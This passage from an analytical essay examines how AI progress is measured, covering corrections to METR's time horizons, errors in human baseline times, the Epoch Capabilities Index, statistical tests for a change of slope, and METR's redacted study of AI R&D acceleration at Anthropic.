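| 3 | 183 minutes | 183 minutes |

With the flat stretch, the horizon grows 23-fold in one step and doubles in each of the others. The 23-fold step occurs because the model passed a large group of tasks of about equal difficulty whose human times happened to range from 2 to 30 minutes, not because its ability jumped.

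METR's published horizons look more like the last column. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item response fit to METR's chart, and the abilities nearly matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched less closely. METR's chart can therefore show ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

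The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 begin among these models, so the correction probably affects their slopes more than the slope of the line from 2019. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit to each model does not use release dates. They call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and write that "we do not challenge it here".

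Even a good fit to METR's time horizons does not establish that two tenfold increases in time horizon are equally large improvements in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent equal improvements.

The time a task takes humans also has to predict how difficult it is for AI. It predicts this well across METR's software tasks as a whole but poorly within the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on understanding videos and a 2026 study of labour-market tasks by Mertens and colleagues as cases where the link was weak overall. An analyst could still calculate a horizon in such fields, but a longer one might not mean that a model can do much more.

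### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post of 29 November, recalculated the horizons, allowing for small samples, failed attempts and tasks whose times were only estimates. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
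|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Shift all times by as much as people typically differ from one another | 2.3 times higher or lower |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, probably because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast horizons grow. If METR's human times were all half as long as they should be, correcting them would double every horizon and raise the line through their logarithms without changing its slope. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would shift by one doubling time. A factor of 2.3 would shift it by 1.2 doubling times, or about five months if horizons double every four months.

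METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. Suppose three engineers each finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six. The average successful time is two hours, but the four engineers spent twelve hours in total on three solutions, or four hours per solution. Counting the time spent on failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths, and so raises the time horizons of the models that solve those tasks.

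The doubling time is less reliable if the error in the human times grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical engineer would need. For example, the human time might be correct for a one-minute task and half the true value for a task measured at 16 hours, with the error growing evenly in between on a logarithmic scale. The growth between those points would then be 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one, and progress would have been faster than METR's chart shows.

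### The dispute over the human baselines

Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the human data more fundamentally. He argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers, and that it has been less open about this than about other limitations. He also considers the tasks too artificial to show whether AI will soon replace human workers, and concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" about that from the benchmark.

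The reanalysis of human times answers part of this criticism. The small number of attempts per task adds only modestly to the uncertainty, because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel. A bias that affects all tasks equally could change the horizons a lot without changing the doubling time. But if METR's acquaintances are unusually fast only on tasks of certain lengths, the doubling time is wrong too, and recalculating the existing data cannot rule this out. Measuring how long randomly recruited engineers take on a sample of short and long tasks would test this directly.

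Witkin and METR agree on many of the facts about how realistic METR's tasks are, but they disagree about whether a trend on these tasks is still informative. Witkin acknowledges that Kwa and colleagues themselves list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. For example, all the tasks are scored automatically, none requires working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources.

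METR has also compared trends across other domains. When readers cited this comparison as a defence, Witkin replied in a comment on his Transformer article that he does not accept the other benchmarks as independent evidence. He said that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks have similar problems of realism, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of the benchmarks. If he is right, the trends could agree partly because of shared errors. Shared errors in the human times would produce a false slope only if they grew with task length, while targeted training could produce one by itself.

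In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with data from inside AI companies. He notes that METR's task times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. On METR's chart, the 80% success horizon reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For actual work inside AI companies, Naam puts the same horizon at nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

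If these gaps were constant, they would delay forecasts without changing the doubling time. Naam argues that they are widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. A widening gap would challenge the trend more seriously than a low level alone. Unlike a fixed test, however, company data depend on what employees choose to ask of AI. If they hand over harder work as models improve, success at a given task length can stagnate despite the improvement.

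### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

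Placing a strong model requires tasks that it fails, so longer tasks address the problem that made Claude Opus 4.6 so hard to place. They also bring back the problem of converting human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, writing before the update, warned that the relationship between the two is not guaranteed to stay straight beyond the range of the existing tasks. In the invented example above, a second flat stretch starting at 24 hours would let a model with a 24-hour horizon reach 384 hours by gaining only 0.4 units of ability. If difficulty instead rose by two units per doubling, the model would need to gain two units to reach 48 hours. The chart could therefore show explosive growth or a slowdown even if ability improved at the same rate.

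Human times also become harder to measure as tasks get longer, because paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive. The more METR has to rely on estimates instead of measurements, the more the slope depends on whether the estimates are equally accurate at all task lengths.

METR also tested models on work that no program can score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America relates this contrast to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction. Growth in horizons on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how fast models are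 improving at the parts of research that depend on judgement.

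## Whether capability indices show an acceleration

A time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks, partly to reveal changes in the pace of progress. Epoch has since reported that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR has reported that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed after October 2025. Both claims compare slopes, so they depend on what one point on the scale means.

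### From benchmark scores to one scale

The index uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model with C = D scores 50%, and a larger α means that scores rise faster as capability increases. If s is the score as a fraction, solving for capability gives

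C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose a benchmark has D = 130 and α = 0.1. Model P scores 50% on it and model Q scores 88%. The logarithm is 0 for P and about 2 for Q, so P has a capability of 130 and Q has a capability of about 150.

A harder benchmark, also with a slope of 0.1, can extend the scale. If Q scores 27% on it, Q is 10 points below its difficulty, so the difficulty is 160. If model R scores 73%, it is 10 points above that difficulty, at 170. P and R have no benchmark in common, but we can calculate that they are 40 points apart because Q was tested on both benchmarks.

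The capability estimates depend on the slopes as well as the scores. If the harder benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the same results would put R at 160 and reduce the distance between P and R to 30 points. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This works best when many models have scores on the same benchmarks, but most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

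### Whether every point is worth the same

Progress accelerates if the gains in equal periods get larger. Judging this requires a scale on which one point always represents the same improvement. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that the index lacks such a scale. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%, but other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and give the two rises different sizes.

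Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because even replacing the index values with ranks gives much the same overall picture. He is more concerned about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

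He adds that the index and METR's time horizons may show the same trend on different scales. On METR's tasks, the share of tasks solved rises by about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a similar rule for the index, in which about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The table applies this rule to four invented models, released a year apart, and also gives their scores on a benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.1.

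| Year | Index | Horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 27% |
| 1 | 140 | 40 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 160 minutes | 73% |
| 3 | 160 | 640 minutes | 88% |

Progress is steady when measured on the index, but it accelerates when measured in minutes of time horizon and eventually slows when measured by benchmark score. Lewis points out that if minutes were units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than the entire earlier history of AI, because METR estimates their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes.

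### Findings that do not depend on the unit

Any rescaling that preserves the order of the models also preserves who held the record on a given date and how many months a developer needed to catch up with a rival. It also preserves some comparisons of speed. If one developer takes a year to get from the level of model A to that of model B, and another takes two years, the first is faster on every such scale because both covered the same distance.

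A sudden bend in the trend is also harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. A smooth rescaling of the index multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Only a scale that itself bends at that index level could create or remove the bend.

Lewis suspects that the index does bend in this way. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, around the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He calculates that the new benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's suite has a similar divide between its very short tasks and its longer ones, so the accelerations in the index and in time horizons might have a common cause in how they are measured. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from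 conclusive. The equation adjusts for steeper slopes, so they create an acceleration only if that adjustment is wrong.

A shared unit can be useful for prediction even if its points do not represent equal improvements. The equation predicts a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on, and anyone can check that prediction. Rescaling C would change the form of the equation but not the predicted scores. For forecasts over time, analysts can choose a scale on which past progress followed a straight line and see whether new models stay on it. "Progress accelerated" then means that the old line started to predict scores that were too low, which analysts can test.

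### How to test for a change of slope

The usual test fits a line with one bend:

index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. If the analyst chose τ before seeing the data, a standard test shows whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Analysts usually choose τ by trying many dates and keeping the one that fits best. Even a straight trend with random noise will seem to bend somewhere, and the search picks the date where it seems to bend most, so the standard test underestimates how often chance produces such a result. To correct for this, analysts can simulate thousands of straight trends with realistic noise, run the same search on each, and count how often the best bend improves the fit at least as much as the best bend in the real data does. This is better than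 multiplying the false-alarm rate by the number of dates tried, which would overcorrect because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.

A single high score can also look like a change of slope. Suppose seven models, released half a year apart, score 100, 105, 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130, and the eighth scores 141 instead of the expected 135. A line that bends at the seventh model fits perfectly and shows progress speeding up from 10 to 22 points a year, although the evidence for this is a single model. The next two scores would show what had happened:

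| Explanation | Eighth model | Ninth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually high score | 141 | 140 | 145 |
| A lasting step, then the old slope | 141 | 146 | 151 |
| A steeper slope | 141 | 152 | 163 |

### Epoch's breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this kind of fit to models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted the line to the 17 of 149 models that had the highest score so far when they came out. It tried 5,000 breakpoints, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to an acceleration of 90%. For METR's time horizons, Epoch found an acceleration of 40%, with the break in October 2024.

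Epoch compared this fit with a straight line using AIC and BIC, scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with each adjustable number. It counted the breakpoint as one, which partly corrects for having searched for it. The bend scored better on both, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 under AIC. But the ordinary AIC penalty is too small for only 17 points, and the usual small-sample version lowers the ratio to about 4.

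Epoch's published figures also imply that adding the bend reduces the squared error of a straight-line fit by 42%. If Epoch had fixed the bend's date in advance, an improvement this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming independent errors. Because Epoch searched for the date instead, the true probability is higher, and calculating it would require a simulation like the one described above.

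Epoch resampled the 17 points 2,000 times. The bent line had a lower AIC than the straight line in 90% of the samples and a lower BIC in about 80%. The pattern therefore does not depend on one or two models, but this resampling does not measure how often a straight trend would produce the same pattern. In a separate resampling of the full dataset, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint was March 2023 to August 2024.

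The size of the speed-up also depends on where the data begin. The first four of the 17 models came out within 14 weeks of each other, and their scores rise from 104 for Gopher to 119 for GPT-3.5. The first model in a dataset automatically counts as the best so far, so some early points may not represent the frontier. The table shows refits of Epoch's published scores with the breakpoint held at 8 April 2024.

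| First model in the fit | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |

Epoch reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. Without those models there is still a speed-up, but its size changes substantially. The last two speed-ups lie outside Epoch's interval, because the resampling used to compute it does not account for the choice of starting date. In the last row, the slope before the break depends mainly on two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose scores differ by less than a point although they came out almost a year apart.

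### Testing the acceleration on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by searching. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to a given date, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added the next model and repeated both steps. It ran this test on the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

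On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted better than a single straight line. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch also separated the two groups knowing that reasoning models had done well, so that fit benefits somewhat from hindsight.

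WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks, and developers have not specifically trained them to work under those conditions. Lewis notes that WeirdML has a relatively shallow slope, which would fit his explanation that the other accelerations come partly from steeper benchmarks. The result is not enough to choose between these explanations, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and a real break could easily go undetected.

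In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. A different scale could change the ratio between these rates, because they come from almost entirely different score ranges. The best non-reasoning models rose from 126 to 138, while the best reasoning models rose from 137 to 162. Non-reasoning models took until February 2025, more than five months, to match the score that o1-mini reached in September 2024. This delay does not depend on the scale, but it is uncertain because the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

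Since September 2024, the record scores have followed a straight line. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, when the line was at 162.0. No model released by mid-August had passed that score, although the line had risen to 164.5 by then. The gap was still within the range Epoch expected, so the public frontier showed no second acceleration.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR did find a second acceleration when it examined one company, Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees over eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the work.

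The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

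Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration. The 95% interval does not include this uncertainty because it describes the noise within one method. The estimate was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of its competitors.

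The estimated speed-up also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to 1.6 times. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

### A single step or a steeper slope

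Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that METR's data on unreleased models rule out explaining the faster growth as a single step. Under that explanation, Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of its predecessors, and progress before and after it continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz was sceptical of this explanation but considered it a valid reading of the data on Anthropic's public models alone.

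The two explanations predict different results as more models appear. If progress normally adds r points a year and a single step adds J points, the average speed-up over T years is

1 + J/(r × T)

After a single step with r = 12 and J = 6, the speed-up is 2 at half a year, 1.5 at one year and 1.25 at two. If the slope doubled permanently, the speed-up would stay at 2. The speed-up from a step should therefore shrink over time, but the later of two estimates was higher. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR later got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models.

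This is evidence against a single step, but it is not strong. Both figures lie well within METR's interval. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the new models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October. Models from such a short period could also reflect a second step, and only later models can show whether the steeper slope lasts.

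Unreleased models also make it harder to compare dates fairly. Suppose a company progresses at a constant rate, and an analyst dates its older models by their release and its newest ones by the end of training, three months before release. The newest models then appear three months early, and over a one-year period this alone would make progress look 1.25 times as fast. The analyst can avoid this by using the end of training for every model, or by comparing released models only with other released models.

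### How much of the gain was catching up

Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Epoch's scores for public models allow a rough check of this. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus held the record. By the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the record back. The table gives growth in ECI points per year, calculated from the best score at the start and end of each period.

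| Best model | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to 9 June 2026 | September 2025 to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| From any developer | 14.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |

Up to the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's growth was 1.7 times its earlier rate, compared with 1.2 times for the frontier as a whole. Most of the company's apparent acceleration on this index therefore came from falling behind and then catching up, which supports Naam's objection. The speed-ups also depend on the end date. Two months later, with no new record, Anthropic's had fallen to 1.4 times and the frontier's had disappeared.

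These calculations use only the first and last score of each period, and each score is uncertain by several points. They also leave out Mythos Preview, which is not in Epoch's table, and the unreleased models. They therefore cannot refute METR's estimate, but they show why a faster rise at one company does not necessarily mean that AI as a whole is improving faster.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to the use of AI in research, but considers this figure very uncertain. If the rate has risen to 1.9 times its old value and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

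Naam also compares the index with work inside AI companies. Index scores convert to 80% time horizons that are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. At five ECI points per doubling, a factor of 33 equals about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress at Epoch's current rate.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

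Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

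Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, arguing that a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress should let the public examine the evidence.

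The missing material matters most for explaining the acceleration and predicting whether it will continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Testing Lewis's explanation would require different data, namely each internal model's score on every benchmark in AECI. An analyst could then recalculate the speed-up without the newest and steepest benchmarks and see how much remained.
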